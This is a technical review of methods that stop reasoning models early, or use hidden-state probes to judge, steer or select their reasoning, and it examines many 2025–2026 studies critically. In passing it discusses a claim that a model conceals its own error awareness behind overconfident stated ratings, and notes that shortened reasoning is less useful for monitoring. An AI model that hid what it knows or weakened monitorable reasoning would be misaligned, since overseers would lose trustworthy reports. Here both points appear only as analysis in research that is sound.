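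Training may also explain the excess. Kang and colleagues trained versions of two ordinary models on correct solutions, cutting the solutions off after a different number of candidate answers for each version, from one to six. The versions trained on six-answer solutions wrote an average of 5,636 more tokens after their first answer than those trained on one-answer solutions. Their accuracy was about four points higher, almost entirely because their first answers were better. The distilled models in Zhang and colleagues' study also learned from long solutions, so they may keep checking mainly because their training examples contained repeated checks.

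The word "know" also implies more foresight than the probe detects. By the end of a chunk, the argument and its answer are already in the text, so the probe is checking a written answer. Subhnil and colleagues tested how well correctness could be predicted from the text alone. For two Qwen3 models, a hidden-state probe predicted the correctness of complete attempts with an AUROC of 0.81. A classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked and where the final answer appeared, reached 0.77 to 0.78. Adding the probe's score to the text features improved the prediction, but most of the signal was available without the hidden states.

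Zhang and colleagues also had no question-only baseline, and Bulut expects that controlling for difficulty would substantially shrink their results. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) gives some support for this. In its reasoning task, a baseline of four difficulty features beat every probe of hidden states from before the answer when tested on new kinds of data.

The fixed cut-off in the stopping experiment can't settle this, because it allows every problem the same number of chunks. A score based only on the question would stay constant through a trace, so the rule would stop at the first answer on easy problems and never stop early on hard ones. That alone could beat a fixed cut-off. Kang and colleagues tested a similar approach on Qwen3-8B, using a classifier that read only the question to choose whether to stop at the first or third candidate answer. On the MATH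 problems, always stopping at the first answer lowered accuracy from 97.4% to 94.4% and reduced token use by 49%. With the classifier, accuracy was 96.0% and token use fell by 38%.

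## When stopping early is safe

A stopping rule is safe if it rarely causes a model to get a question wrong that it would have got right with full reasoning. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, measure this as the share of all questions that a model answers correctly with full reasoning but incorrectly when the rule stops it. If, out of a hundred questions, a rule turns four correct answers into wrong ones and one wrong answer into a correct one, the share is 4%, although accuracy falls by only three percentage points.

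One study compared every stopping rule with the simplest alternative, giving all questions the same number of tokens. When each method was allowed to lose at most 5% of questions, the fixed budget saved an average of 20.5% of tokens across 15 combinations of model and task, and a trained rule that reads trial answers saved 22.7%. A method that saves 20% compared with full reasoning may therefore be no better than a fixed budget.

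### Ten rules on the same reasoning

*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) divides the methods into those that read the model's internal state and those that read its output. The first group usually applies a classifier to hidden states and needs no extra text. In the second group, Answer Convergence and Dynasor make the model answer at intervals and stop once the answers agree. DEER and EntroCut need only a short continuation, and measure the model's confidence or uncertainty about each word. DTSR asks the model to rate whether its reasoning so far is sufficient, and stops if the rating is high enough.

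The researchers then tested ten stopping rules on five open models of up to about 20 billion parameters. They used eight benchmarks covering mathematics, science and general knowledge, programming, and factual questions that invite false answers. They let each model finish reasoning, then replayed the stored text to find where each rule would have stopped, so all the rules were tested on the same reasoning. The token counts include any trial answers.

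The efficiency score compares each rule with an "oracle" that uses the right answers to give each question the smallest of twelve token budgets that produces a correct response. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time without reasoning and 90% with the oracle. Half of that gain would bring it to 65%. If the oracle reaches 65% using at most 800 tokens per question, and a rule needs a limit of 2,000 to do the same, the rule scores 800/2,000, or 0.4, at that level. The final score is the average over 1,000 such levels, and any level the rule cannot reach counts as zero.

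The table gives results for two of the models on mathematics, science and general knowledge, with the efficiency score in brackets. PUMA, described below, checks for repetition before it prompts for an answer.

| Rule | What it reads | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | | 82.4% | 82.1% |
| Statistical Early Exit | Uncertainty during the reasoning | 82.4% (0.19) | 84.1% (0.18) |
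| PUMA | Repetition, then trial answers | 79.9% (0.28) | 78.4% (0.17) |
| DEER | Confidence in a trial answer | 77.3% (0.38) | 74.0% (0.19) |
| EntroCut | Uncertainty in a short continuation | 77.3% (0.38) | 74.1% (0.21) |
| Answer Convergence | Agreement of trial answers | 74.1% (0.29) | 72.1% (0.16) |
| DTSR-1 | The model's own rating | 70.4% (0.28) | 53.9% (0.05) |
| Thought Calibration | Hidden states | 66.1% (0.22) | 51.9% (0.04) |
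| TERMINATOR | Hidden states | 45.0% (0.09) | 63.3% (0.08) |
| No reasoning | | 38.1% | 51.3% |

Statistical Early Exit kept its accuracy mainly because it saved very few tokens. DTSR-1, a variant of DTSR that adds the request for a rating to the existing text, used far fewer tokens, but on Qwen3.5-9B it was barely more accurate than answering without reasoning.

The rules did worse outside mathematics and science. On programming problems, the best efficiency score was below 0.15 for four of the five models. A short trial answer is of little use there, because the first 20 tokens of a program are often just import lines and a function header. On factual questions, stopping early could be worse than not reasoning at all. Qwen3.5-4B was right 56.9% of the time with full reasoning and 52.4% without any, but only 46.5% with DEER.

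The efficiency scores understate how well the methods perform because the oracle has twelve chances to benefit from a lucky guess, which matters most on yes-or-no questions. The low scores for the two hidden-state methods also partly reflect how badly such classifiers transfer between subjects, since Nguyen and colleagues retrained both on competition mathematics and then applied them to every subject.

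### What a forced stop leaves behind

Most failures in the audit came from stopping before the model had a reliable answer. Waiting longer is also risky, because the model can lose a correct answer. When one rule stopped GPT-OSS-20B on a correct answer, rules that stopped later in the same reasoning gave a wrong answer in under 4% of cases on the three mathematics benchmarks, but in 13% on graduate-level science questions.

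Some of these reversals happen by chance because the model samples its answers, so Nguyen and colleagues drew eight answers at each of many random stopping points. The average drop in accuracy from an earlier point to a later one was 1.2 percentage points more than chance would produce. They also examined 56 reversals by hand. In 23 of them, the forced answer changed from right to wrong, or back, while the answer written in the reasoning stayed the same, so a forced answer is an imperfect measure of what the model has concluded.

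Forcing a model to stop does not always end its reasoning either. At early stopping points, nearly half of Qwen3.5-4B's final answers contained words that suggest further reasoning, such as "wait" or "actually", while GPT-OSS-20B's had almost none. Word matching is a crude test, but if a model keeps reasoning in its answer, stopping early saves fewer tokens than the length of its chain of thought suggests.

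Stopping early also leaves less reasoning for a reader to check. Another language model rated how well the remaining reasoning supported the final answer, on a scale from 10 to 100. Even among correct answers, the average rating was lower for shortened reasoning than for full reasoning in 63 of 64 comparisons. With DEER on GPT-OSS-20B, it fell by 5.6 points on programming and by 18.9 on graduate-level science. A stopping rule can preserve accuracy while making the chain of thought less useful for monitoring. The ratings cover only the visible argument, so they can't show whether either version accurately reflects how the model reached its answer.

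### Setting a threshold from held-out data

*LYNX* is a hidden-state method that can run while the model writes. It checks whether to stop only when the model produces "hmm", "wait" or "alternatively". To collect training data, its developers made the model answer just before each of these cues and labeled the cue safe to stop at if the answer was right. A small neural network then learns to predict this label from the hidden states of three layers at the cue. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' first probe-based exit method, *LYNX* doesn't need a second language model to find and grade intermediate answers.

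In one example, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half as much white, and the model must give the total. The model restates the question and writes "Hmm". The probe's score at that point is 0.84, and the rule lets the model continue. After reaching the answer, 3, the model writes "Wait". The score is now almost 1, and the rule stops the model after 258 tokens instead of 1,105. The score of 0.84 came before any calculation, so it presumably reflects how easy the question is.

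LYNX sets its threshold by split conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples kept out of the probe's training. Suppose these include 19 unsafe cues, and the two highest scores among them are 0.97 and 0.91. To stop at no more than 10% of unsafe cues, LYNX would set the threshold at 0.91 and stop only at scores above it. If a new unsafe cue comes from the same source as the other 19, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20 among them. It exceeds 0.91 only if it ranks in the top two, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%. For a 5% error rate, the threshold would be 0.97. In general, with n unsafe cues and an error rate δ, the threshold is the kth lowest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − δ) rounded up.

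The method works for any probe, since a poor one only makes the rule stop less often at safe cues. But the 10% limit is on the share of unsafe cues at which the rule stops, and the share of stops that are wrong can be much higher. If 80 of 100 cues are unsafe, the rule stops at about 8 of them. If it also stops at 16 of the 20 safe cues, a third of its stops are wrong. The limit also applies to each cue separately, and a long chain of thought may contain dozens, so the chance of at least one wrong stop can exceed 10%.

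*LYNX* says that its threshold limits wrong exits, but the printed formula uses only the scores of safe cues. That would instead limit how often the rule misses a safe chance to stop. The program probably uses unsafe cues as well, because in the paper's examples the rule stops only after ruling out the label "unsafe". Either way, the paper does not establish the guarantee it describes.

The guarantee would also require new questions to resemble the held-out ones. LYNX sets its threshold on MATH problems and applies it unchanged to other benchmarks. For QwQ-32B at the 95% confidence setting, it saved 22% of the tokens on a 500-problem version of MATH, and accuracy fell from 91.0% to 90.8%. On GSM8K it saved 26%, but accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.7%. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge it saved 25% with no loss of accuracy.

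Some of the largest reported gains from stopping early come from attempts that would otherwise run out of tokens before giving an answer. Stopping early raised Llama-3.1-Nemotron-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 65.0% to 85.5% and used 92% fewer tokens, largely because the model often hit the 13,000-token limit when it reasoned in full.

Dong and colleagues set stopping rules to lose at most 5% of questions on one benchmark, then tested them on another. Their trained rule and the fixed budget each exceeded that limit in 18 of 44 cases. With Qwen3-8B, the trained rule lost 21.6% of questions when moved from GSM8K to the harder MATH problems. Resetting the threshold using questions from the new benchmark brought the average loss back under 5% in every case.

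To certify with 95% confidence that a stopping rule loses fewer than 5% of questions, we need at least 59 labelled questions, even if the rule loses none of them. If a rule loses 5% of questions, the chance that it loses none of n is 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 59.

### Reading single neurons

NEAT, the method of Liu and colleagues, trains no probe and uses no labels for right and wrong answers. It finds MLP neurons that raise the probability of the marker that ends the reasoning, and keeps those that are consistently most active near the end of a chain of thought. It then records their average activity at the point where the model stops by itself.

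While the model works on a new question, NEAT compares the current activity of these neurons with that average. If the match is close, NEAT ends the reasoning. If the match is weaker, it only blocks words such as "wait", so the model continues but is less likely to start another check. NEAT therefore detects that the model is about to finish, which can also happen when its answer is wrong.

NEAT saved 22% to 28% on average, depending on the model, with little change in accuracy. On Qwen3-8B, it saved 23.0%, and its accuracy across four benchmarks was 75.6%, compared with 75.7% for full reasoning. DEER saved 41.7%, but its accuracy was 68.2%. A third method, CGRS, blocks the same kind of words as NEAT whenever the model is confident in a trial answer. It saved 29.5% with 75.8% accuracy, slightly better than NEAT on both measures, though NEAT did better on a Llama model. Much of NEAT's accuracy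 advantage over DEER may therefore come from blocking words, which is a gentler intervention. Nguyen and colleagues left NEAT out of their test because blocking words changes the rest of the reasoning, so they could not use a replay.

### An answer can persist before the reasoning is finished

Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) show in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* that stopping when trial answers agree often fails, because a model can repeat a wrong answer several times before it reaches the right one. On one MATH problem, they forced an answer every 64 tokens and got 37 ten times in a row. A rule that requires three matching answers would have stopped at token 256 and returned 37, but the model went on to reach the correct answer, 46.

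Agreement is good evidence when it comes from separate attempts, because a mistake in one need not appear in the others. Trial answers within one chain of thought all depend on the same earlier text, so they can repeat the same mistake. They may also be guesses the model makes only because it is forced to answer. Mo and colleagues tested this by asking for an answer at the same points with two different wordings. The two answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of the reasoning, but only 16% by the final third. Forced answers are, at least early on, much less settled than the answers a model writes in its own reasoning, which Kang and colleagues found rarely change.

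On 1,500 attempts at MATH problems, when three successive answers first agreed, they were correct only 50.5% of the time, while full reasoning was right 90.7% of the time. Requiring more matching answers makes stopping more reliable but saves fewer tokens. Stopping after twelve matching answers saved 32% of the tokens, but 10.6% of the stops returned an answer that the model would later have abandoned. Of these 216 stops, 155 kept the model from correcting a wrong answer, and only 16 saved a right answer that it would have lost. With 24 or more matching answers, the share of stops that returned an answer the model would have abandoned levelled off at about 7%, and requiring 30 saved only 8% of the tokens.

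Mo and colleagues then fixed criteria for success and tested 3,520 versions of the rule on two models and three mathematics benchmarks. The strictest criterion allowed accuracy to fall by at most one percentage point and required savings of at least 10%. The others allowed larger losses but required larger savings. No version met any of the criteria. Among versions that lost at most one point, the largest saving was 0.2%. DEER met all the criteria, and its most cautious setting saved 28.2% with a loss of 0.33 points.

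DEER measures confidence instead of agreement, and only at natural breaks in the reasoning instead of at fixed intervals. Checking agreement at those breaks raised the best safe saving from 0.2% to 3.9%. Measuring confidence at fixed intervals raised it from 0.2% to 13.9%, so both changes help, but the signal matters more than the timing.

The 0.2% figure makes the failure look somewhat worse than it was. Mo and colleagues weighted each benchmark equally, including one with only six problems per run in the part used for selection. When they pooled all the problems, the best safe rule fell just short of the required saving. The problems were all competition mathematics, and the result concerns agreement used alone.

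### Checking for repetition, or challenging the answer

*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) describes PUMA, which keeps the agreement test but delays it until the reasoning starts to look repetitive. PUMA uses a small embedding model, which turns text into vectors, to compare each reasoning step with the one before. Min and colleagues trained this model to distinguish steps that make progress from those that repeat earlier work. When a step looks repetitive, PUMA prompts the reasoning model for a trial answer, then does so again at the next repetitive step. It stops the reasoning only if the two answers match, confidence in the first is above 0.98, and confidence in the second is no more than 0.03 lower.

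Across five models and five benchmarks, PUMA used 26.2% fewer tokens, even counting those used for trial answers, and average accuracy did not fall. With R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, it used 35.6% fewer tokens and accuracy rose from 58.0% to 60.2%. Answer Convergence used 81.9% fewer tokens with the same model, but its accuracy was 35.1%.

The rise from 58.0% to 60.2% is mostly noise. Two of the five benchmarks have only 30 problems each but count as much in the average as the larger ones, and three extra problems solved on one of them account for nearly all of the rise. On the two largest benchmarks, accuracy fell by 0.4 and 2.0 points. PUMA also did worse in Nguyen and colleagues' audit, where it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on mathematics, science and general knowledge from 80.2% to 65.1%. The audit used a confidence threshold of 0.90 instead of 0.98, which may explain part of the loss.

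Cheng, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *SABER*, take a different approach, which is to challenge the answer and see whether it holds. When the model writes "Wait", SABER starts two short branches from the same point. In one, the model summarises and answers. The other begins with a claim that the previous reasoning was incorrect, and then asks for the corrected answer. SABER samples several answers in each branch and computes

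stability = α × overlap + (1 − α) × e^(−3d)

where the overlap measures how far the two sets of answers match, d is the difference in average confidence, and α sets the weight of each part. Suppose the first branch gives 24 four times, and the second gives 24 three times and 12 once. The sets share three answers out of five distinct entries, so the overlap is 0.6. If d is 0.05 and α is 0.7, the stability is 0.42 + 0.26, or 0.68, and the model continues. If all eight answers had been 24, it would be 0.96, just above the threshold of 0.95 that Cheng and colleagues use for Qwen3 models.

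Across three models, SABER reduced reasoning tokens by 30% to 40% and slightly raised accuracy. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose from 75.7% to 76.0%, while DEER saved fewer tokens and reached 74.7%. But the reported results use different values of α on different benchmarks, and on the two where Cheng and colleagues compare values, they report the one that scored best. On olympiad problems, Qwen3-8B scored 61.5% with the chosen α and 58.8% and 58.4% with the other two, compared with 59.0% for full reasoning. With a fairer choice of α, SABER would probably still save tokens but might not improve accuracy.

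### Hidden states or outputs at equal cost

Published comparisons between hidden-state and output methods give mixed results. With QwQ-32B on MATH problems, LYNX and DEER were nearly identical, each saving about 22% with accuracy close to 91%. On GSM8K, DEER saved more and was slightly more accurate. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, LYNX was clearly better on GSM8K, scoring 78.7% with a 55% saving, while DEER scored 69.1% with a 59% saving.

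Dong and colleagues ran a more controlled test with Qwen3-8B, holding every rule to the same limit of 5% lost questions. Under their output rule, the model gives trial answers at up to 14 points, and the rule combines confidence, agreement, the number of tokens used so far and the frequency of words such as "wait". The hidden-state rule applies a linear probe at the same points, and the model gives an answer only when the rule stops the reasoning.

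| Rule | Tokens saved, MATH | Tokens saved, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | 13.7% | 31.1% |
| Output rule | 25.2% | 26.0% |
| Hidden-state probe | 14.1% | 18.9% |

The probe saved less than the output rule on both benchmarks, and on MATH it was no better than a fixed budget. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, the fixed budget did best. Even with full reasoning, the model gets about a quarter of those questions wrong, and stopping early on that quarter doesn't lower accuracy. For the same reason, Dong and colleagues trained their rules to predict whether stopping is harmless, and counted it as harmless on questions the model would fail anyway. A probe trained only on correctness, like Zhang and colleagues', would let the model keep reasoning on those questions.

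The probe overtakes the output rule if each trial answer requires the system to process all the earlier reasoning again at a quarter of the price of new text. The output rule then saves nothing, while the probe still saves 9.5% on MATH and 14.7% on MMLU-Pro. But such prices are typical of commercial services that bill for resent text, and those services don't give customers access to the hidden states the probe needs. On their own server, Dong and colleagues found that reprocessing the text made the time per token at most 4% longer than in full reasoning.

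So there is no good evidence yet that hidden states give a better stopping signal than outputs for the same compute. The test covers only one model and one linear probe, whose AUROC was about 0.7 on both benchmarks. A stronger probe might do better, and a later section describes one that uses attention to combine the hidden states of many tokens.

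## Using the signal to correct or select reasoning

Stopping rules mainly save tokens. To turn wrong answers into right ones, a system would have to use the signal to change the reasoning or to pick the best of several attempts. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) tried four such methods and gained almost nothing. They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning it reflects how well the reasoning is going but can't redirect it. But the four methods were poor tests of whether the signal plays any part in the reasoning.

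### Confident wrong answers

Yuan and colleagues worked mostly with Qwen2.5-3B, an ordinary model that they prompted to solve MATH problems in numbered steps. They ran it once on each of 100 problems and trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the last token of each solution. A high probe score predicts an error. On 200 other problems, the probe's AUROC was 0.95, compared with 0.82 for checking whether five attempts agreed and 0.67 for asking the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 5. The model's average rating was 4.87 for correct solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones.

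On a sample of 89 attempts, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.79 after the first step and 0.80 with the full solution, so it isn't clear how much the later steps add.

The labels are also doubtful for some models. Qwen2.5-72B solved only 33% of the problems, while the 3B model solved 53% and a 1.5B model 35%. The largest model is surely not the worst at mathematics, so many of its "errors" were probably answers that were unfinished or misread by the grading program. The study capped solutions at 512 or 1,024 tokens. A probe can easily recognise an unfinished solution from its last token, which may be why the 72B model had the highest AUROC of the nine models tested, at 0.98.

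*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, while probes on the same questions reach AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found a similar gap in a reasoning model, which stated too much confidence on factual questions although a linear probe on its hidden states was well calibrated. The proposed remedy is to train the model to state the probe's probability.

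A model may say "5" because it has settled on an answer, regardless of what its hidden states contain about the chance of error. This explanation is simpler than Yuan and colleagues' description of the model as concealing what it knows. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that in 15 of 16 tests on reasoning models, stated confidence predicted the model's decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

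The other evidence for concealment, the word-frequency classifier's low AUROC of 0.59 on the first step, is weak because such a classifier can't check arithmetic. In one of the paper's examples, 52 cows each give 5 litres of milk a day, and the model must find the total for a week. It multiplies 260 by 30 instead of 7 and rates its confidence 5 out of 5. The probe detects the error, but the error is also plain from the text. On Kirin's puzzles, a better text classifier matched the probe.

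### Correct and wrong attempts at the same problem

To control for difficulty, Yuan and colleagues sampled five attempts at each of 50 problems. For problems with both correct and wrong attempts, they compared the probe's error scores between the two groups. The effect size d is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the spread of the scores.

| Model | Problems with mixed results | Average score, correct | Average score, wrong | d |
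|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 18 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14 | not reported | not reported | −0.30 |

If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a d of 0.55 to 0.69 corresponds to a within-question AUROC of about 0.65 to 0.69, which is a real signal but far weaker than 0.95. The effect almost disappears for the 14B model. It is reversed for the only reasoning model, though 14 problems are too few to rule out a modest effect. The probe's AUROC for the reasoning model was 0.85 across different problems, but question difficulty could account for all of it.

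### Four attempts to use the probe

The first method was steering. Let ŵ be the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1. During generation, Yuan and colleagues changed the hidden state h to

h′ = h − α(h·ŵ)ŵ

The number h·ŵ is how far h extends along the error direction, and the formula multiplies it by 1 − α. Setting α to 1 removes this component, and setting it to 2 reverses its sign. The largest gain in accuracy was from 60% to 64%, for Qwen2.5-7B at α = 8. The same setting lowered the 3B model's accuracy from 53% to 47%.

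This formula can raise the predicted chance of error instead of lowering it. With α set to 2, an h·ŵ of 3 becomes −3, which lowers the predicted chance of error, but an h·ŵ of −3 becomes 3, which raises it. Adding a fixed multiple of ŵ would avoid this problem.

The second method was to sample N attempts and keep the one with the lowest error score f:

r* = argmin f(r) over the N attempts r

| Accuracy with N = 12 | Random choice | Probe | Majority vote | Perfect choice |
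|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 56% | 62% | 75% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% | 70% | 75% | 91% |

The correct answer was nearly always among the attempts, but the probe seldom picked it. This experiment tests whether the probe can recognize correct attempts, not whether the signal is causal, because choosing between finished attempts doesn't change any hidden states. Like David's probe, it was trained on one attempt per problem, so it may mostly have learned to detect how difficult a problem is.

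To test self-correction, the researchers asked the model to review its solution and fix any errors. Doing this every time lowered accuracy by three points for both models. Doing it only when the first answer was wrong, which requires the answer key, raised accuracy by one point. If the model made the same revisions in both tests, out of 100 problems the 3B model fixed one of its 40 wrong answers and changed four of its 60 correct answers to wrong ones. A perfect probe would not have helped much, because the model rarely fixed an error even when asked to review a wrong answer.

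The last method was activation patching, on problems with both correct and wrong attempts. The researchers blended hidden states from a correct attempt into a new one:

h′ = (1 − α)h_wrong + αh_correct

With an even blend (α = 0.5), accuracy fell from 65% to 0% for the 3B model and from 33% to 7% for the 7B model. Yuan and colleagues consider this their best evidence that the signal is not causal.

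However, replacing the states entirely did less damage than blending them. Accuracy was 35% for the 3B model and stayed at 33% for the 7B model. The two attempts use different words, so an even blend averages states from different points in different sentences, and the later layers may be unable to use the result. Blending states from two correct attempts would be a useful control. If accuracy also fell to zero, the original collapse would show only that blending breaks the computation.

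In the same experiment, subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. These percentages match 5 and 7 correct answers out of 15, so the difference is probably two answers, which is too small to support either side.

### What a shared direction can change

*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri et al., 2026) provides better evidence that a decodable signal may be useless for correction. The model in the study has only 3 million parameters and was trained on a game in which the player combines numbers from a set of six to reach a target. For example, 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 can make 425 as 10 × 50 − 75. The model writes out each move and can go back to an earlier position.

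Near the end of an attempt, linear probes predicted success with an AUROC of about 0.94. Nwadike and colleagues then tried steering with the probes' weights, with the difference between the average states of correct and incorrect attempts, and with vectors optimised directly to make correct answers more likely, varying the layer, position and strength. In the best cases they show, steering corrected 5 of 256 answers and made 3 or 4 others wrong.

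They also tested whether steering kept the target reachable at the next move, but the reachability labels may contain mistakes. The paper's example of a dead end, with 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450 left, can still reach 425 as 450 − (50 ÷ 10 × 3 + 10). Such mistakes wouldn't affect the results for final answers, because scoring an answer only requires checking an expression.

Steering did change how long the attempts were and how often the model backtracked. That makes sense, because a direction shared by all problems can change a habit such as backtracking, but it contains no information about which step is wrong in a particular problem. For example, the cow calculation needs a 7 instead of a 30, and another solution may need a different formula.

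A signal can affect the reasoning without making it more accurate. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, found this in three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. Whenever a model proposed an answer, they added a sentence asking for its confidence from 0 to 9. They then subtracted the average hidden state of 100 low-confidence cases from the average of 100 high-confidence cases to get a confidence direction.

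Adding this direction after the models proposed an answer partway through their reasoning led them to propose an answer about 4.2 fewer times and write about 1,300 fewer tokens. Subtracting it led to about 4.8 more proposals and 2,500 more tokens. Accuracy changed little in either case. When Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues added a small amount of the direction from the start of generation, the reasoning was 8% to 20% shorter, and average accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.3 points, depending on the model.

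So confidence can influence when a model commits to an answer, much as it influenced abstention in Gemma. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues caution that models may not naturally use this direction as strongly as steering does. They also derived the direction from stated confidence, so it may differ from the one that predicts correctness.

He and colleagues improved accuracy with directions that seem to be shared across questions. They learned a separate direction for each phase of the reasoning and added it when Llama-3.1-8B reached that phase. Accuracy rose from 79.3% to 84.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 47.3% on MATH. In 1,000 GSM8K attempts, the steering would fix about 80 of 207 wrong answers and spoil about 26 of 793 correct ones. Sampling new attempts would also fix some answers, but on average it would spoil just as many. One likely reason for the better result is that they compared attempts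 at the same question, so their directions could not just represent difficulty. The steering may still work by changing a general habit, such as how carefully the model proceeds.

### Moving a state from the reasoning to a direct answer

Patching can also work without any other intervention in the computation. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on GSM8K twice, once with step-by-step reasoning and once with an instruction to give only the answer. They replaced the hidden state of the last token in the answer-only prompt with that of a single token from the reasoning, at the same layer, and then let the model continue normally.

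Without reasoning, the two models solved 8.7% and 19.8% of the problems. At least one patch led to the correct answer for 99.5% and 99.7% of the problems, including most of those where the original reasoning had failed. But the researchers tried every token at about half the layers, or more than 2,500 patches for a typical solution. If 500 patches each had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one would succeed more than 99% of the time. The success rate per patch, about 20% to 35% depending on the model and layer, is more informative.

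A patch can succeed without containing the answer. Llama was right 62.5% of the time when the patch led it to write out full reasoning, compared with 10.8% when it gave only a final answer. Patches from early tokens worked best, even though the original solution had barely begun by then. Much of the effect may therefore come from overriding the instruction not to show steps. When Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced successful patches with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% still led to the correct answer. The content of the state therefore usually matters, though a random disturbance is sometimes enough.

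Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, turned these patches into a separate direction for each question. They labelled a state "recovering" if patching it in produced the correct answer and "failed" if it did not. With c⁺ as the average recovering state for a question and c⁻ as the average failed state, the direction is

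d = c⁺ − 0.5c⁻

Before the model generated anything, they rotated the last state z of the answer-only prompt to point along d, keeping its length:

z′ = ‖z‖ · d/‖d‖

The table shows average accuracy over 25 tasks in arithmetic, logic, language and other kinds of reasoning.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 46% | 52% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 69% | 77% |
| Rotated towards the question's own direction | 85% | 86% |
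| Rotated towards the average failed state | 9% | 16% |
| Rotated towards the task's average direction | 46% | 50% |

When each question had its own direction, the models wrote about 19 tokens on average, compared with 197 and 245 for step-by-step reasoning. In one problem, Ali has $21 and receives half of Leila's $100. Llama answers 121 when told to give only the answer, but after the rotation it writes that 21 + 50 = 71.

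These results show that changing one hidden state can determine whether an answer is right, so states formed during reasoning can causally affect the answer. They don't provide a way to correct a model, because the labels come from the answer key. Most of the tasks are multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions. If the correct answer is "yes", the recovering states are those that make the model say "yes", and their average may just be a direction for saying it. The comparison with step-by-step reasoning is therefore unfair. One could test whether the average is such a direction by labelling states according to whether they produce a chosen wrong answer, then checking whether the resulting direction leads to that answer just as reliably.

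A practical method would need to find the direction without the answer key. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained a model to predict the direction from the prompt alone, but accuracy stayed at the answer-only level. Directions averaged over a task also generally failed, but they helped in arithmetic, raising Llama's accuracy on GSM8K from 9% to 32%. Perhaps arithmetic questions share a need to write out the steps, which a common direction can encourage.

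The study also suggests why steering with a probe's weights might fail. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n, where s is 1 for good states and −1 for bad ones, and n is unrelated noise. The best probe computes x₁ − x₂, which equals s. But good and bad states differ on average only in x₁, so steering along the probe's weights also changes x₂, which is unrelated to quality. For the 150 probes that Mehrafarin and Konstas trained to recognise recovering states, the weights pointed in a very different direction from the difference between the averages. The median cosine similarity with a close equivalent of that difference was 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen, where 1 means the same direction.

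### Selecting steps with a larger probe

A signal can help choose between continuations even if it isn't causal. *ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) uses a probe to score each reasoning step in place of a process reward model, which is a separate language model that reads a solution and scores its steps.

ReProbe is a small transformer with fewer than 10 million parameters. One version reads the hidden states from all layers at every token in a step, combines them into one vector and predicts whether the step is correct. Ni and colleagues trained it on about 32,000 solutions to 10,800 mathematics problems. Either DeepSeek-R1 or the model that wrote the solution labelled each step.

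They used the scores in a beam search that keeps five partial solutions, samples five next steps for each, and keeps the best five of the resulting 25. Choosing at every step can be much more effective than choosing between finished solutions. Suppose a solution has ten steps, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, so a single attempt succeeds 35% of the time. With a perfect judge, choosing between two complete attempts would raise this to 58%, while choosing between two candidates at each step would raise it to 90% for the same number of generated tokens.

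With Qwen3-8B in its non-thinking mode, beam search with ReProbe averaged 76.6% over seven benchmarks in mathematics, planning and general knowledge. The best process reward model reached 71.6%, and single attempts averaged 67.6%. Compared with single attempts, beam search with ReProbe raised accuracy on calendar planning from 23.5% to 48.0% but lowered it on MATH from 92.4% to 86.8%. Beam search generates many more tokens than a single attempt, so part of the average gain comes from extra computation.

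ReProbe has advantages over Yuan and colleagues' probe. It was trained on thousands of solutions instead of 100, and it uses every token in a step. Correct and wrong steps can occur in the same solution, so it can't predict the labels from the question's difficulty alone. It also leaves the hidden states unchanged, so it can't damage the computation.

ReProbe was trained only on mathematics, yet it detected wrong steps in planning and general-knowledge problems better than the reward models did. In MBZUAI's *Verifying language model reasoning from the inside out* (2026), Artem Shelmanov, who helped lead the work, attributes this to confidence being "more or less universal across domains". Not every probe transfers this well, since the one that Yuan and colleagues trained on MATH had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on multiple-choice science questions.

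The advantage is smaller when ReProbe chooses between complete solutions. On GSM8K, a majority vote over ten attempts was 97.6% accurate, and the four versions of ReProbe scored between 96.1% and 97.8%. On two sets of general-knowledge questions, ReProbe was more accurate than majority voting by about two to five points.

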